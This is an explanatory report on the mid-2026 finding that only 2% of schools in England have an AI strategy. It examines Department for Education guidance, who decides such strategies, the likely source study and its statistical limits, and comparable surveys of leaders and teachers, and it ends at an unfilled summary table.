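# The June 2026 finding that 2% of schools in England have an AI strategy

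## What an AI strategy is and who decides on one in England's schools

On 30 June 2026 the technology news site TechRadar reported a study finding that only 2% of schools in England have a formal strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Schools there were already using AI routinely. How worrying the figure is depends a good deal on what counts as a strategy and whether anyone has told schools to write one. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own school systems and rules.

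### What schools use generative AI for

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, that produces text, images or other material from a user's typed instructions. It writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its replies can be fluent but wrong, and can include invented facts or quotations. The Department for Education (DfE), which is responsible for schools in England, therefore tells staff to check whatever the software produces.

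Wespieser reports in *From novelty to normal* that lesson planning is the most common use of AI among teachers, at 54%, compared with 41% for letters to parents and 11% for use during a live lesson. She draws on Teacher Tapp, an app that puts short daily questions to a panel of teachers in England. To plan a lesson, a teacher might use Aila, an AI assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes free teaching materials. Aila prompts the teacher for details such as the subject, year group and number of questions, then drafts material to fit the national curriculum.

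A teacher marking essays can upload them to an AI tool with the mark scheme and receive draft comments to correct before the pupils see them. The Department for Education warns school leaders in *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026) that pupils own the rights in their work. A teacher who put an essay without permission into a tool that is trained on its users' material would infringe those rights, and if the essay identified the pupil, data protection law would also apply.

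The same DfE material includes an administrative example from Cornerstone Church of England Primary School. Tim Clarke, the school's digital leader, describes using AI to condense a 100-page report of inspection data into a summary that governors could follow. He also estimates that AI halved the time he and the deputy heads needed to analyse data before meetings on pupils' achievement.

Pupils' own use of AI matters most in homework. A pupil can paste a physics problem into an AI tool, copy out the working and hand in a correct answer without practising any physics. The DfE calls this risk cognitive offloading, meaning that the pupil uses the software in place of the thinking the task was supposed to exercise.

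### Strategy, policy and digital strategy

An **AI strategy** is a school's plan for what it wants AI to achieve, who is responsible, which tools and training it will use, and how it will judge results. An **AI policy** is a set of rules on how staff or pupils may use AI. A **digital technology strategy** is a wider plan for devices, networks and software, and may cover AI.

A hypothetical secondary school, Ashdown Road, has a digital technology strategy that runs to 2029. It covers new laptops, better Wi-Fi in the science block and a move to a single suite of office software, but it does not mention AI. Last year a teacher pasted a class's reports into a free chatbot, and the headteacher responded with a two-page AI policy. Under the policy, staff may use only the assistant built into the school's office software, nobody may enter a pupil's name, and pupils must declare any help from AI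 in their coursework.

Ashdown Road has no AI strategy. Nobody there has decided what AI should achieve, such as shortening lesson planning or helping weak readers, and nobody is responsible for finding out whether it works. To create a strategy, the leaders might decide that the science department will use the assistant to cut planning time this year, a named deputy head will run the trial, science staff will train in September, and governors will see the hours saved and the pupils' test results in July. A researcher who asked about both would record that the school has an AI policy but no AI strategy.

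In the Department for Education material, Jeff Howson, AI consultant to the Osborne Cooperative Academy Trust, describes the trust's strategy in four phases. The trust researched practice elsewhere, then set up groups to steer the work, including one made up of students. It then introduced regular training, and after that taught staff and students how AI works and where it goes wrong. Howson's short account covers people, training and purpose, but not how the trust will judge results.

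Aylesbury High School started with staff training because students were likely to begin using AI at once. Olivia Raven, an assistant headteacher, recalls that a school would normally start with the strategy and work backwards. The school blocked most AI tools until teachers knew more, then opened some up. It then consulted governors, students, staff and parents, and only after that matched AI to its priorities. For part of that time the school had no strategy, though its leaders were plainly thinking hard about AI.

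Without a strategy, a school can adopt AI by habit. James Clements, headmaster of Forest Preparatory School, writes in *Building human-centred schools* that without a clear educational reason for using AI, adoption becomes reactive and driven by workload pressure. He wants leaders to ask whether each use widens pupils' capacity to think and create or merely speeds up production, a question they can't answer with even a careful list of permitted tools.

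### Who decides

In a **council-maintained school**, the local council provides the funding, but a governing body sets the school's direction, oversees its spending and holds the headteacher to account. Governors are volunteers, including parents and staff. The headteacher runs the school day to day and would normally draft an AI strategy for the governors to question and approve. The council may give advice or supply IT services.

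A **stand-alone academy** is a state school outside council control. Central government funds it, and a charitable trust runs it under an agreement with the government. The trustees, whom many academies still call governors, are legally responsible for the school. In practice, the headteacher proposes an AI strategy and the board approves it, much as in a maintained school.

A **multi-academy trust** is a charity that runs several academies under one board of trustees and a chief executive. The board publishes a scheme of delegation, which sets out the decisions it keeps and those it passes to headteachers or local committees. The board can therefore write one AI strategy for all its schools or leave each to write its own. The Harris Federation decides centrally. Jonathan O'Donnell, its AI lead, explains in the Department for Education toolkit that a council of senior staff from primary and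 secondary education, cyber security and compliance agreed first on principles, then on uses, and then on which tools to approve. A headteacher in a trust like this may have written nothing about AI and still work under a detailed plan, so anyone counting schools with a strategy has to decide how to treat that headteacher's answer.

A **private school** belongs to a proprietor, which may be a person, a company or a charity. If the proprietor is a charity, the school's governors are usually its trustees. The head and the proprietor decide on AI, with no council or academy trust above them. The school must still meet the government's standards for independent schools.

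Governors and trustees oversee a school's use of AI rather than choosing the tools. Samira Sadeghi, director of trust governance at the Confederation of School Trusts, a membership body for academy trusts, argues in *AI is not primarily a technology issue. It's a governance issue* (2026) that boards need no technical expertise but must make sure that AI is safe, ethical and accountable. The DfE suggests that a board name one governor to follow AI or digital technology and to help the data protection officer and the IT lead read a tool's terms of use. It adds that governors will need some training. Sadeghi also points out that suppliers are building AI into products that schools already use, often without the school having sought it. A software update can therefore introduce AI that the board's approved strategy does not cover.

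### What the DfE asks of schools in December 2026

The Department for Education's policy paper *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023, last revised on 12 August 2025) allows schools to choose their own uses of generative AI as long as they comply with their wider legal duties. Schools should weigh the benefits and risks of each use in their own setting and, as Clements notes, they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they produce with AI.

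The leadership toolkit is more practical. It consists of a presentation and a series of videos, which the DfE first published on 10 June 2025. The current version, for the 2026 to 2027 school year, is dated 19 May 2026 (Department for Education, *Using AI in education*, 2025). Leaders first audit where their school stands on strategy, policies, staff training, curriculum, student use and procurement. They then work through the videos on safety, possible uses and planning, and return to the audit to see what has changed.

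On strategy the advice is the same in both versions. The DfE wants schools to treat AI as part of their wider digital strategy. It lists four matters to settle:

- a clear purpose for using AI;
- a link to the school's development plan;
- systems that can support AI safely;
- training for staff.

It also suggests a steering group and regular checks on whether AI is working. It is even less prescriptive about rules. A school "may decide" to write an AI policy or may add AI to its existing policies. Bukky Yusuf, deputy headteacher at Edith Kay School, gives the reasoning in one of the videos. She expects a standalone AI plan to fail because nothing ties it to what the school is trying to improve.

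A school that fully followed this advice would have a document called a "digital strategy" that covered purpose, responsible people, training and a way of checking results. Its headteacher could truthfully answer either yes or no when asked whether the school had a formal AI strategy, which makes such strategies difficult to count.

The 2026 version of the toolkit is more cautious about pupils' use of AI than the first edition, the Department for Education's *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2025). The department added passages on the harm to learning when pupils use AI to skip the hard part of a task. It also changed a line that it quotes from its own policy paper, from saying that AI "can support every child and young person" to saying that it "has the potential to" do so.

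The product safety standards are mainly for the companies that make the tools. The DfE published them in January 2025 as "expectations", and the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) says only that schools "may also find them helpful" when assessing products. The current version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), dates from 19 January 2026 and covers filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, intellectual property, testing and governance. It also has four new standards on cognitive offloading, emotional dependence on a chatbot, harm to users in distress, and manipulation for commercial gain. The law firm Stone King's *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards* explains these additions. Suppliers must now build filtering into the product instead of relying on an add-on.

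Schools cannot leave this to suppliers, however, because the Department for Education tells leaders in the toolkit that they are responsible for making sure any AI tool they bring in is appropriate and safe. That is a heavy demand on a small primary school with no IT staff, which in practice will have to trust much of what a supplier says.

The DfE's digital and technology standards come closest to requiring a strategy. The DfE wants all schools to meet six core standards by 2030, on broadband, wireless networks, network switches, cyber security, filtering and monitoring, and digital leadership and governance. Under the leadership and governance standard, a school should put a senior leader in charge of digital technology, keep registers up to date, include technology in its disaster recovery plans, and have a digital technology strategy that it reviews every year. The DfE tracks whether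 schools have such a strategy through its *Technology in Schools survey* (IFF Research, 2025). But the strategy doesn't have to mention AI, and a plan for laptops and cabling would count.

More is on the way. A consultancy is working on national standards for teachers' use of AI, under a contract reported in Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026). In November, the DfE proposed compulsory safety standards for products, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

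### What the law and inspectors require

No law appears to require a school in England to have an AI strategy. This is partly an inference, because the DfE never says that a strategy is optional, but its wording consistently suggests that it is. Schools "can consider" the steps in the toolkit, and they are free to choose how they use AI. In April 2026 the junior education minister Olivia Bailey answered a parliamentary question about AI in primary education. Her answer, *Primary Education* (Bailey, 2026), directed schools to the policy paper and the product safety standards, both of which are guidance.

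Schools have general legal duties that also apply to their use of AI. *Keeping children safe in education* is statutory guidance, so schools must have regard to it and need a good reason to depart from it. Under this guidance, they must filter and monitor what pupils can reach online, including chatbots. Data protection law requires schools to have a lawful basis before they put personal information into an AI tool, and copyright law protects pupils' work. A school could meet all of these duties with a sound AI policy and a competent data protection officer, even if it had no AI strategy. A school with a strategy could still break the law, for example by uploading a spreadsheet of personal information without a lawful basis.

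Inspection puts little pressure on schools to plan for AI. Sir Martyn Oliver, the chief inspector of Ofsted, which inspects state schools and some private schools in England, said in a press release that it does not directly evaluate the use of AI (Ofsted, 2025). Inspectors can, however, consider how a school's use of AI affects children's outcomes and experiences. By Oliver's account, a school with no visible problem would have little to explain even if it had no strategy, while one whose marking software gave pupils misleading feedback could be asked about the feedback whether or not it had a strategy. Ofsted also issued guidance on how inspectors look at AI, and the DfE added a summary of it to its policy paper in August 2025.

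## The study behind the 2% figure

### Where the figure comes from

The 2% figure probably comes from a joint report by Teach First, a charity that trains teachers and school leaders, and Accenture, a global consulting and technology company. This is unconfirmed because the headline and summary of Hale's (2026) TechRadar article, *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies*, name no organisation.

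Teach First and Accenture's *AI in schools* could be the study behind the figure. It concerns school leaders in England and, much like Hale, criticises schools for already using AI without managing it deliberately. The timing is also plausible, because Teach First lists the report above items from February 2026, and the list seems to run from newest to oldest.

However, the 2% figure appears in neither Teach First's summary of the report nor an account by Francis Hintermann, an Accenture colleague of two of the researchers (Hintermann, in *Everyone’s an AI student*). Its absence is a little odd, because both organisations wanted to persuade readers that schools should plan their use of AI, and 2% would have made the case more forcefully than the figures they chose. Both accounts also lack the phrase quoted in Hale's headline, that AI is "already embedded in day-to-day teaching and learning".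 Hale may have been writing about a different study, in which case the joint report's design and findings have no bearing on the 2%.

### Who answered, and for whom

Teach First and Accenture surveyed school leaders to look for trends across schools, and interviewed leaders to learn how they see AI and make decisions about it. Both methods depend on leaders' own accounts. The researchers don't describe reading any school's strategy, so a "formal strategy" would be whatever each leader understood the term to mean.

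The study's public summary omits the number of leaders surveyed, the number of interviews, the dates, the recruitment method, the question wording and any weighting. The full report, which the summary links to, would normally include these details. Without them, readers can't tell exactly what the 2% figure measures.

Hale gives the figure as 2% of schools, but a survey of leaders produces a percentage of leaders. The two percentages can differ widely if some respondents run more than one school. Suppose 100 leaders reply. Ninety-eight are headteachers of single schools with no AI strategy, and two are chief executives of multi-academy trusts, each with 20 schools that all follow a trust-wide strategy. Only 2% of the leaders have a strategy, but they account for 40 of the 138 schools, or 29%. The two percentages would be the same if the researchers surveyed one headteacher per school and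 each headteacher counted a trust's plan as the school's own.

It is also unclear which schools the researchers covered. Teach First refers to school leaders across England and mentions no restriction by age group. Hintermann calls the work "a study of English secondary schools", but that may be loose wording in a newsletter written mainly for businesses. Most schools in England are primaries. If the survey is the source of the 2% and left primaries out, Hale's headline applies a finding about secondary schools to a much larger and rather different group.

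The other 98% may include schools that were still developing a strategy. A leader whose draft is waiting for the governors' approval will answer no to a yes-or-no question, but might choose "in development" if that were an option. The choice of answers can greatly affect the result. When the law firm Browne Jacobson (2025) surveyed school leaders, 9% had an agreed AI strategy and another 31% said that one was in development. Teach First and Accenture describe leaders' approaches as often "fragmented, informal and highly variable", which suggests that many schools were doing something short of a formal strategy, though their summary doesn't include a figure for this.

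Hale's summary links the lack of strategies to schools "struggling to grow adoption safely", which a count of strategies cannot show. To establish that link, a researcher would need to measure safety, for example by counting data breaches or staff who use unapproved tools, and compare schools with and without a strategy. Even then, the strategies might not explain any difference, because well-run schools might be both safer and more likely to write them.

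### How precise the figure could be

A survey of some leaders gives only an estimate for all of them, and the likely error depends on how many replied. If the researchers surveyed 500 randomly chosen leaders, for example, 2% would be ten people. Since 2% is presumably rounded, the actual number could be anywhere from eight to twelve.

The usual first step is to calculate the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary between random samples. For a share *p* and a sample of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.02 × 0.98/500), or about 0.63 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.2 points either side, or a 95% range of 0.8% to 3.2%.

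This shortcut works badly near zero because it treats the uncertainty as equal in both directions, even though a share cannot be negative. The statistician Edwin Wilson devised a better method, which includes every possible true share for which a result of ten in 500 would lie within 1.96 standard errors, calculated from that true share. This gives a range of about 1.1% to 3.6%. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller and a larger sample.

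| Leaders surveyed (assumed) | Leaders with a strategy | 95% range for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 500 | 10 | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.3% to 3.1% |

Even with only 100 leaders, a 2% result from a random sample would suggest that only a small minority of schools have an AI strategy. But the calculation assumes random selection and accurate answers, and no public evidence supports either assumption, which is a more serious problem than the sample size.

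A survey's result can depend on who chooses to reply. In one hypothetical survey, researchers write to 2,000 leaders, of whom 100 (5%) have an AI strategy. Those 100 are busy carrying it out, so only 10% of them reply, compared with 25% of the rest. The researchers receive 10 replies from leaders with a strategy and 475 from those without, and they report 2%. In a second hypothetical survey of 2,000 leaders, only 20 (1%) have a strategy, but half of them reply because they are keen to talk about AI. The others again reply at 25%, so the researchers receive 10 replies from leaders with a strategy and 495 from those without, and they again report 2%. The true share in the first survey is five times that in the second, but the 95% range would look almost identical.

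It is hard to guess which way any such bias ran. People who are keen on a subject often answer surveys about it, which would make 2% too high. If Teach First recruited through its own contacts, the sample might lean towards schools in deprived areas, which may have had less time to write strategies, so 2% could be too low. The DfE reduces this problem in its own panel, *School and college voice*, by inviting leaders at random from the school workforce census, a national record of school staff. This avoids choosing leaders by convenience, though they can still ignore the invitation.

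Misunderstandings also matter more when an answer is rare. Suppose 25 of the 500 leaders had a full plan for AI inside their digital technology strategy, as the DfE recommends, but answered that they had no formal AI strategy. Counting them would raise the share from 2% to 7%, well outside the calculated range. Conversely, if five of the ten leaders who said yes were thinking of an AI policy, the true figure in the sample would be 1%.

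For these reasons, the 2% is better evidence that few leaders would claim a formal AI strategy than of the exact number. A rise to 4% in a later survey could easily come from a different question or different respondents, even if no school had written a new strategy.

### Confidence, skills and cost

The joint report's clearest published numbers are on the barriers to adopting AI. Hintermann reports that 63% of leaders name a lack of staff confidence or skills as the top barrier, and 16% name cost. This difference is far too large for sampling error to explain. With 500 randomly chosen leaders, the ranges would be roughly 59% to 67% and 13% to 19%. Even with only 100, the ranges would be well apart.

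Hintermann concludes that schools have the tools but lack the shared understanding and training to use them well. The claim that they have the tools is open to doubt. If each leader could choose only one top barrier, a school short of both money and skills had to leave one out. Training also costs money, since a school must pay for the teacher's time and often for someone to take the class, so a headteacher who can't afford a training day might reasonably tick "skills" rather than "cost". Teach First and Accenture themselves list funding among the constraints on schools in deprived areas, and warn against assuming that disadvantaged pupils have devices.

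Confidence also has two parts, as Babak Moussavi, one of the Accenture researchers, explained to Hintermann. A person may be unsure how to use AI, or may not trust what it produces. The interviewers met roughly three kinds of school leader:

- eager adopters, who had faith in their own skills and in what the software produced;
- a cautious middle group, who were hopeful about AI but saw its risks and had yet to make up their minds;
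- sceptics, who distrusted the output and in many cases admitted that they did not know how to get good results.

The sceptics' two doubts may reinforce each other. A headteacher who types a vague request for a behaviour policy will get a vague policy back, and may conclude that the software is no good. Training could help, but some distrust is healthy because the output often needs correcting. A training programme that raised teachers' trust without improving their checking would leave a school worse off, even if teachers then reported more confidence in a survey.

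Hintermann does not say how many leaders fall into each group, and interviews of this kind are a poor way to estimate that. The groups also do not correspond neatly to schools with and without an AI strategy. An eager headteacher may try many tools without ever writing a plan, while a sceptical one may write a careful plan to limit the use of AI.

### Leaders who use AI themselves

Teach First and Accenture report that schools are "much more likely to create clear plans" when their leaders use AI and explore it directly. They add that staff in these schools feel more confident and more comfortable trying new things. The leader's own use may not cause the planning, since a leader interested in AI might do both.

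This finding is hard to reconcile with the 2% figure unless "clear plan" means something looser than a formal strategy. If half of the illustrative 500 leaders used AI themselves, and eight of the ten with a formal strategy were among them, then 3.2% of users and 0.8% of non-users would have a strategy. That is a fourfold difference, but with only ten people, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in nine. The researchers would need many more than ten schools with plans to support a confident statement. They may have drawn the link from the interviews, or they may have counted informal plans as well, in which case more than 2% of schools plan for AI.

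### Schools in deprived areas

Teach First and Accenture are most concerned about inequality between schools. They argue that schools serving deprived communities often have less time, less money and fewer senior staff to spare, so they find it harder to experiment with AI or train teachers. Their pupils are also less likely to have a device, digital skills or confidence with technology at home. If each school adopts AI only when it has the capacity, those with the most capacity will learn to use it well first, and existing gaps between pupils will widen.

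Each step is plausible, but the public summary doesn't compare deprived and better-off schools, and the authors describe a "risk" that AI could reinforce inequality, not an effect they measured. If only ten leaders in the sample had a formal strategy, the survey could not have shown much about how strategies vary with deprivation. There is some support from the Sutton Trust, a charity that works on social mobility, which put the share with a clear school-wide strategy for staff at 9% in state schools and 27% in private ones.

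The argument also assumes that well-managed AI helps pupils. If AI mostly saves teachers time, teachers at a school that starts late miss out on some saved hours of planning, but their pupils may lose little. If pupils use AI to avoid the hard part of their work, starting late could even protect them. Deprived schools would be at a disadvantage mainly if other schools had found uses that improve learning, or if their own pupils were using AI anyway without guidance.

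The second of these is likely. Hintermann describes an English school whose internal survey found that more than 80% of its sixth-formers (pupils aged 16 to 18) were already using AI. Hintermann argues from this that a ban would only hide such use, so that some pupils would learn to use AI well and others would not. One school's survey of its oldest pupils can't show how common this is elsewhere, or how pupils would respond to a ban. It does suggest that a school with no plan for AI shouldn't assume its pupils will wait for one before using it.

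### What the researchers recommend

Teach First and Accenture offer school leaders five recommendations, which they word mostly as descriptions of schools that are doing well:

1. Leaders should use AI themselves, and let staff see them do so.
2. The school should be clear about what it wants AI to achieve and where to limit its use.
3. It should begin with practical, low-risk tasks such as lesson planning and administration.
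4. Staff should feel safe to try AI and to refine how they use it.
5. Staff should have regular opportunities to learn from one another.

None of the five recommendations is to write a formal AI strategy. The second comes closest, because it calls for a purpose and limits, and the fifth covers part of the training. But the five don't cover who is responsible for the work or how to judge the results. A headteacher could follow them all and still truthfully answer that the school had no formal strategy. If the joint report is the source of the 2% figure, it seems to treat the lack of a formal strategy as less of a problem than Hale's headline suggests.

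The advice to start with low-risk tasks seems sensible. Teachers normally see a draft lesson plan before pupils do, so they can catch errors, but automated feedback may reach pupils unchecked. "Administration" covers low-risk tasks, such as drafting a notice about the summer fair, but also tasks that could expose very sensitive information, such as summarising a pupil's safeguarding file (the record of concerns about a child's welfare). Schools would need to sort tasks by the data involved and the harm a mistake could do before treating a whole category as safe.

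Hintermann gives the example of a multi-academy trust, a group of schools, that surveyed its staff about their confidence with AI and then held a training day for everyone on the "good, bad and ugly" of the technology. The survey could help the trust aim the training at what its teachers lacked, whether that was practical skill or trust in the output. Repeating the survey a term later could show whether confidence had changed, but the trust would need other evidence, such as hours saved or the quality of lesson plans, to know whether teaching had changed too.

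Other schools in the research spent less. Some named AI champions within departments, teachers who try the tools early and pass on what they learn. Others set up small groups in which staff review their use of AI together. Hintermann says these methods need no large budget or formal curriculum. However, they take time, and a champion who leaves may take most of the school's knowledge of AI with them. Writing down what the champion has learned would help preserve that knowledge and give the school a fair start on a strategy.

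### The authors' interests

Accenture sells advice on the kind of problem the report describes. Its services include strategy and consulting, technology, and operations, and in 2024 it had about 750,000 staff serving clients in more than 120 countries (Accenture, 2024). In April 2026 it gave British businesses a message similar to the one for schools. Matt Prebble, speaking for the company, said that the key to productivity had moved from the technology itself to leadership and how organisations are designed to use it (Accenture, 2026). The company put strategy first in its list of what businesses need to reinvent, by which it meant tying AI spending to clear results.

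Schools may also be useful to Accenture as an example for other clients. Mike Moore, another Accenture researcher on the project, told Hintermann that schools offer "a bit of a test bed" for how small organisations can use AI. Accenture also supports training in digital and AI skills. In June 2026 it announced that programmes supported by one of its initiatives had reached more than a million people in the UK.

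Teach First trains school leaders as well as new teachers, and its Leading Together project was evaluated under a national fund for teaching and leadership (*TLIF Evaluation Teach First Leading Together Project*). A finding that leaders and their staff need confidence and skills supports the case for this work, as does the emphasis on deprived communities, which has long been central to the charity's purpose.

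These interests don't make the findings wrong. Accenture also sells technology services, so a report that schools lacked equipment would have suited it about as well, and schools can follow most of the recommendations without hiring anyone. Both organisations also know the field, and Teach First can probably reach headteachers who would ignore a consultancy. Their interests matter most where the researchers had to make choices, especially in how they defined a formal strategy and which answers they offered. A strict definition produces a lower percentage and a stronger case for outside help, so the exact wording of the question deserves more attention than the percentage.

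## Other surveys of leaders and teachers, and why their figures differ

Other surveys of schools in England have produced figures higher than 2%. In early 2025, 9% of one group of school leaders said they had an agreed AI strategy, and a few weeks later 9% of state school teachers said their school had a clear one. Much higher percentages said yes to questions about AI policies, or about digital technology strategies that deal with AI. The questions varied between surveys, but they overlap enough to show where most of the differences come from.

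### What school leaders said

Browne Jacobson's School Leaders Survey found that 9% of leaders had an agreed AI strategy. It polled more than 200 people, including trust chief executives, executive headteachers (who usually run more than one school), trustees and governors. Together they represented about 1,650 schools. Tes reported the results in *Schools lack expertise in AI, leaders warn* (2025) on 19 February 2025, sixteen months before the 2% figure appeared.

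Many of these leaders seem not to have thought they needed a strategy before they could start. According to Tes, 54% believed their organisation was ready to implement AI effectively. Since only 9% had an agreed strategy, at least five in six of those who felt ready had no agreed strategy. Three-quarters did not agree that their organisation had enough expertise in AI, so at least 29% of the leaders felt ready without thinking they had the expertise. Archibald, writing on the firm's behalf in *How are school leaders navigating the AI revolution?*, words this result more strongly, saying that 75% feel their organisations lack sufficient knowledge. A leader who neither agreed nor disagreed would fit the wording in Tes but not Archibald's.

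Nine per cent of 200 is 18 people. In a random sample, that would put the true share between about 6% and 14%. But a law firm probably reaches its own clients and contacts most easily, and large trusts buy more legal advice than small primary schools. The sample may therefore over-represent organisations with central staff who have time to write strategies.

The DfE's Technology in Schools survey is larger and more careful, but it covers digital technology strategies in general rather than AI strategies specifically. IFF Research questioned 795 leaders of state primary and secondary schools for the survey between January and May 2025, and weighted the replies to match the national mix of school types, sizes and levels of deprivation. Of these leaders, 55% said their school had a digital technology strategy and another 22% said it was developing one. Secondary schools were more likely than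 primaries to have a strategy (70% against 52%).

The agency then asked leaders with a digital strategy in place or in progress what it covered or would cover. Of the 644 who answered, 45% chose an approach to using generative AI safely and appropriately, the least common of six options. The most common, at 76%, was a plan for maintaining equipment. Nationally, then, roughly 35% of schools (0.77 × 0.45) had a digital strategy, finished or in progress, that dealt with AI. If finished strategies were as likely to deal with AI as unfinished ones, about 25% of schools (0.55 × 0.45) already had a finished strategy that did so.

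On that measure, schools look far better prepared than either the June 2026 study or Browne Jacobson suggests, but a passage on safe and appropriate use might be only an AI policy inside a larger document. A full AI strategy also says how the school will judge results, and only 22% of leaders had a formal plan for evaluating any of their technology. If schools that covered AI were no more likely than others to have an evaluation plan, only 5% or 6% of schools would have both (0.25 × 0.22). The real overlap is probably larger, because well-organised schools tend to do both. Even so, requiring an evaluation plan as well could explain most of the difference between 25% and 2%.

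IFF Research drew an initial sample of 12,454 leaders, and only about 6% of them took part. Weighting can correct for having too few small primary schools among the replies, but not too few leaders with little interest in technology. The agency did telephone secondary leaders who had not responded to its emails. Those calls produced 163 of the 795 responses, probably including some from less enthusiastic leaders.

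The DfE asked about AI more directly in November 2024 in *School and college voice*, which surveys a randomly chosen panel of school staff. Of 1,102 leaders, 8% said their school had already made changes to account for generative AI. Another 20% were reviewing or making changes, 28% planned to, 32% had no current plans and 12% did not know. A "change" could be anything from a new homework rule to a full strategy, so the share with a strategy was probably smaller than 8%. Three months later, Browne Jacobson's figure for agreed strategies was 9%. It seems more likely that the firm's respondents were ahead of the average school than that schools moved quickly over that winter.

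*Generation Ready* (Crowley-Carbery and West, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute think tank, uses the 8% figure as evidence that leaders are still tentative about AI. The figure was fourteen months old when the paper came out on 22 January 2026.

In the December 2025 wave of *School and college voice*, the DfE asked 828 leaders whether they knew about its AI support materials, which include the leadership toolkit. About two-thirds knew at least a little about them, and just over half of those, or roughly 36% of all leaders, had used them. Toolkit users are asked to review their strategy, so the leaders who have at least considered writing one probably far outnumber those who would claim to have a formal one.

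### What teachers said

For the Sutton Trust report *Artificial advantage?*, Latham and Montacute (2025) analysed answers about AI that more than 10,000 teachers gave through the Teacher Tapp app between 3 and 14 April 2025. The charity's figures of 9% for state schools and 27% for private schools come from a question on whether the school had a clear school-wide staff strategy on using AI. Across both sectors, 88% of teachers said their school had none. The question covered only strategies for staff, so a school might have thought hard about pupils' use of AI and still have no plan for its teachers.

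Among state schools, teachers' answers varied with their school's Ofsted grade. In schools rated outstanding, 18% of teachers reported an AI strategy, compared with 8% in good schools and 6% in those with lower grades. Formal AI training followed the same pattern, at 35% in outstanding schools and 11% in the lowest-rated group. Ofsted judges how well a school is led, so these gaps may partly reflect leaders who plan everything carefully, including AI.

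The differences between schools with richer and poorer intakes were smaller. Latham and Montacute compared schools by the share of pupils who receive free school meals. In the most affluent quarter, 26% of teachers had received formal training and 52% said nobody had clear responsibility for monitoring AI. In the most deprived quarter, the figures were 18% and 58%. These modest gaps offer only limited support for the fear that deprived schools are falling far behind in planning.

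Even among the 4% of teachers whose schools expected them to use AI, 65% said their school had no staff strategy for it, and 37% said nobody was responsible for monitoring it. These figures reflect what the teachers knew about their schools' arrangements.

The National Education Union, which represents teachers and support staff, asked about AI policies rather than strategies. Its *State of education* covers about 10,000 members teaching in English state schools, surveyed between 5 and 16 February 2026. (The union gives the total as 9,408 in one place and 10,311 in another.) The union weighted the answers to match the national workforce. Of these teachers, 49% said their school had no AI policy for either staff or pupils, 31% said it had policies for both, and 66% said it had none for pupils.

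These three figures imply that 17% of schools had a policy for staff only (the 66% with no pupil policy minus the 49% with no policy at all) and 3% had one for pupils only. Schools were therefore more likely to have a policy for staff than for pupils, although pupils' homework is where AI most obviously threatens learning.

Counts of written policies may also understate how many schools have rules. When IFF Research put a similar question to 489 IT leads (the staff in charge of a school's technology) in early 2025, 22% said their school had a policy on safe and appropriate use of generative AI, and 23% did not know. Secondary schools were again more likely to have one, at 34% to 20%. Yet 73% of leaders in the same research said their school restricted pupils' use of generative AI in lessons. Many schools must have been enforcing rules that they had not written down, or that the IT lead did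 not think of as an AI policy.

### State and private schools

Private schools are much further ahead of state schools in planning for AI than in using it. Latham and Montacute found that private school teachers were three times as likely as state school teachers to report a clear staff strategy, and about twice as likely to have had formal training (45% to 21%). The gap in use was smaller, with 71% of private school teachers having used AI for work in the previous month, compared with 60% in state schools. Lesson planning was the most common use, at 44% in both.

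The mix of primary and secondary teachers in the sample might exaggerate the gap between private and state schools. Secondary schools plan more for technology than primaries, so if the private school teachers mostly taught older pupils, they would report more strategies for that reason alone. The training figures suggest that this is not the main explanation. Among secondary teachers, 53% in private schools and 25% in state schools had received formal training, compared with 32% and 17% among primary teachers. Private school teachers were roughly twice as likely to have had training at both levels, though the gap was wider in secondary schools (28 percentage points against 15).

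Money and staff time probably matter more. A private school with a large leadership team can assign someone to follow AI. In private schools, 42% of teachers said nobody had clear responsibility for monitoring it, compared with 57% in state schools. Even so, 71% of private school teachers said their school had no staff strategy, so the typical private school, like the typical state school, does not have one.

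The gap between private and state schools extends to what pupils learn about AI. The Tony Blair Institute conducted its own poll of 7,817 teachers through Teacher Tapp on 2 July 2025. Crowley-Carbery and West report that private school teachers were almost three times as likely as state school teachers to teach pupils what AI is, and 2.5 times as likely to teach them how to use it. The mix of schools could affect this comparison a good deal, since it seems to include primary teachers, few of whom would expect to teach young children about AI. In state secondary schools alone, one teacher in five taught pupils what AI is and how it works, 27% supported pupils in using it to learn, and 10% used it in teaching their subject.

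### How many teachers use AI

Teachers' use of AI has risen fast on every repeated measure. Teacher Tapp has asked the same question several times since April 2024, in a series reproduced by Latham and Montacute. The share of teachers who had used a general AI tool for school work in the past week rose from 20% to 54%, while the share who had never used one fell from 41% to 16%. In the union's surveys, use for day-to-day work rose from 53% in 2025 to 76% in 2026. In the DfE's panel, 50% of teachers had ever used generative AI in their role in November 2024, compared with 82% of primary and 78% of secondary teachers in December 2025. The earlier DfE wave included special schools and the later one did not, but that could account for only a small part of the rise.

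Even surveys from the same months can disagree. In the first half of 2025, IFF Research found that 44% of teachers used generative AI, while the Sutton Trust's April poll found that 62% did. IFF Research counted teachers who used it at least sometimes for specific school activities, whereas the Sutton Trust counted anyone who had used it at least once in the past month. A teacher who had asked ChatGPT for a single quiz in March might count as a user only in the April poll. Teachers who answer questions on a phone app every day may also be more comfortable with new software than teachers the DfE selects from staff records.

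Teachers' use of AI varies widely by subject, age and region. In the April 2025 poll, 70% of English teachers had used AI in the past month, compared with 45% of maths teachers. Use was 69% among teachers in their twenties and 54% among those over 50, and it was higher in London (67%) than in Yorkshire and the North East (56%). It was the same, at 61%, in state schools with rich intakes and those with poor ones. A school's plans for AI seem to have rather little to do with whether its teachers use it, at least on this crude measure.

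How teachers learned to use AI is less clear. Crowley-Carbery and West report that 91% of teachers who use AI are entirely self-taught. Only three months earlier, the Sutton Trust's poll found that 23% of all teachers had received formal training in the past year. Both results could be literally true only if nearly every teacher who had never used AI had received formal training in it. More likely, teachers could describe themselves as self-taught even if they had attended a training session.

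### The figures together

The table lists the main results, with strategies and other signs of planning at the top, policies in the middle and use of AI at the bottom.

| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
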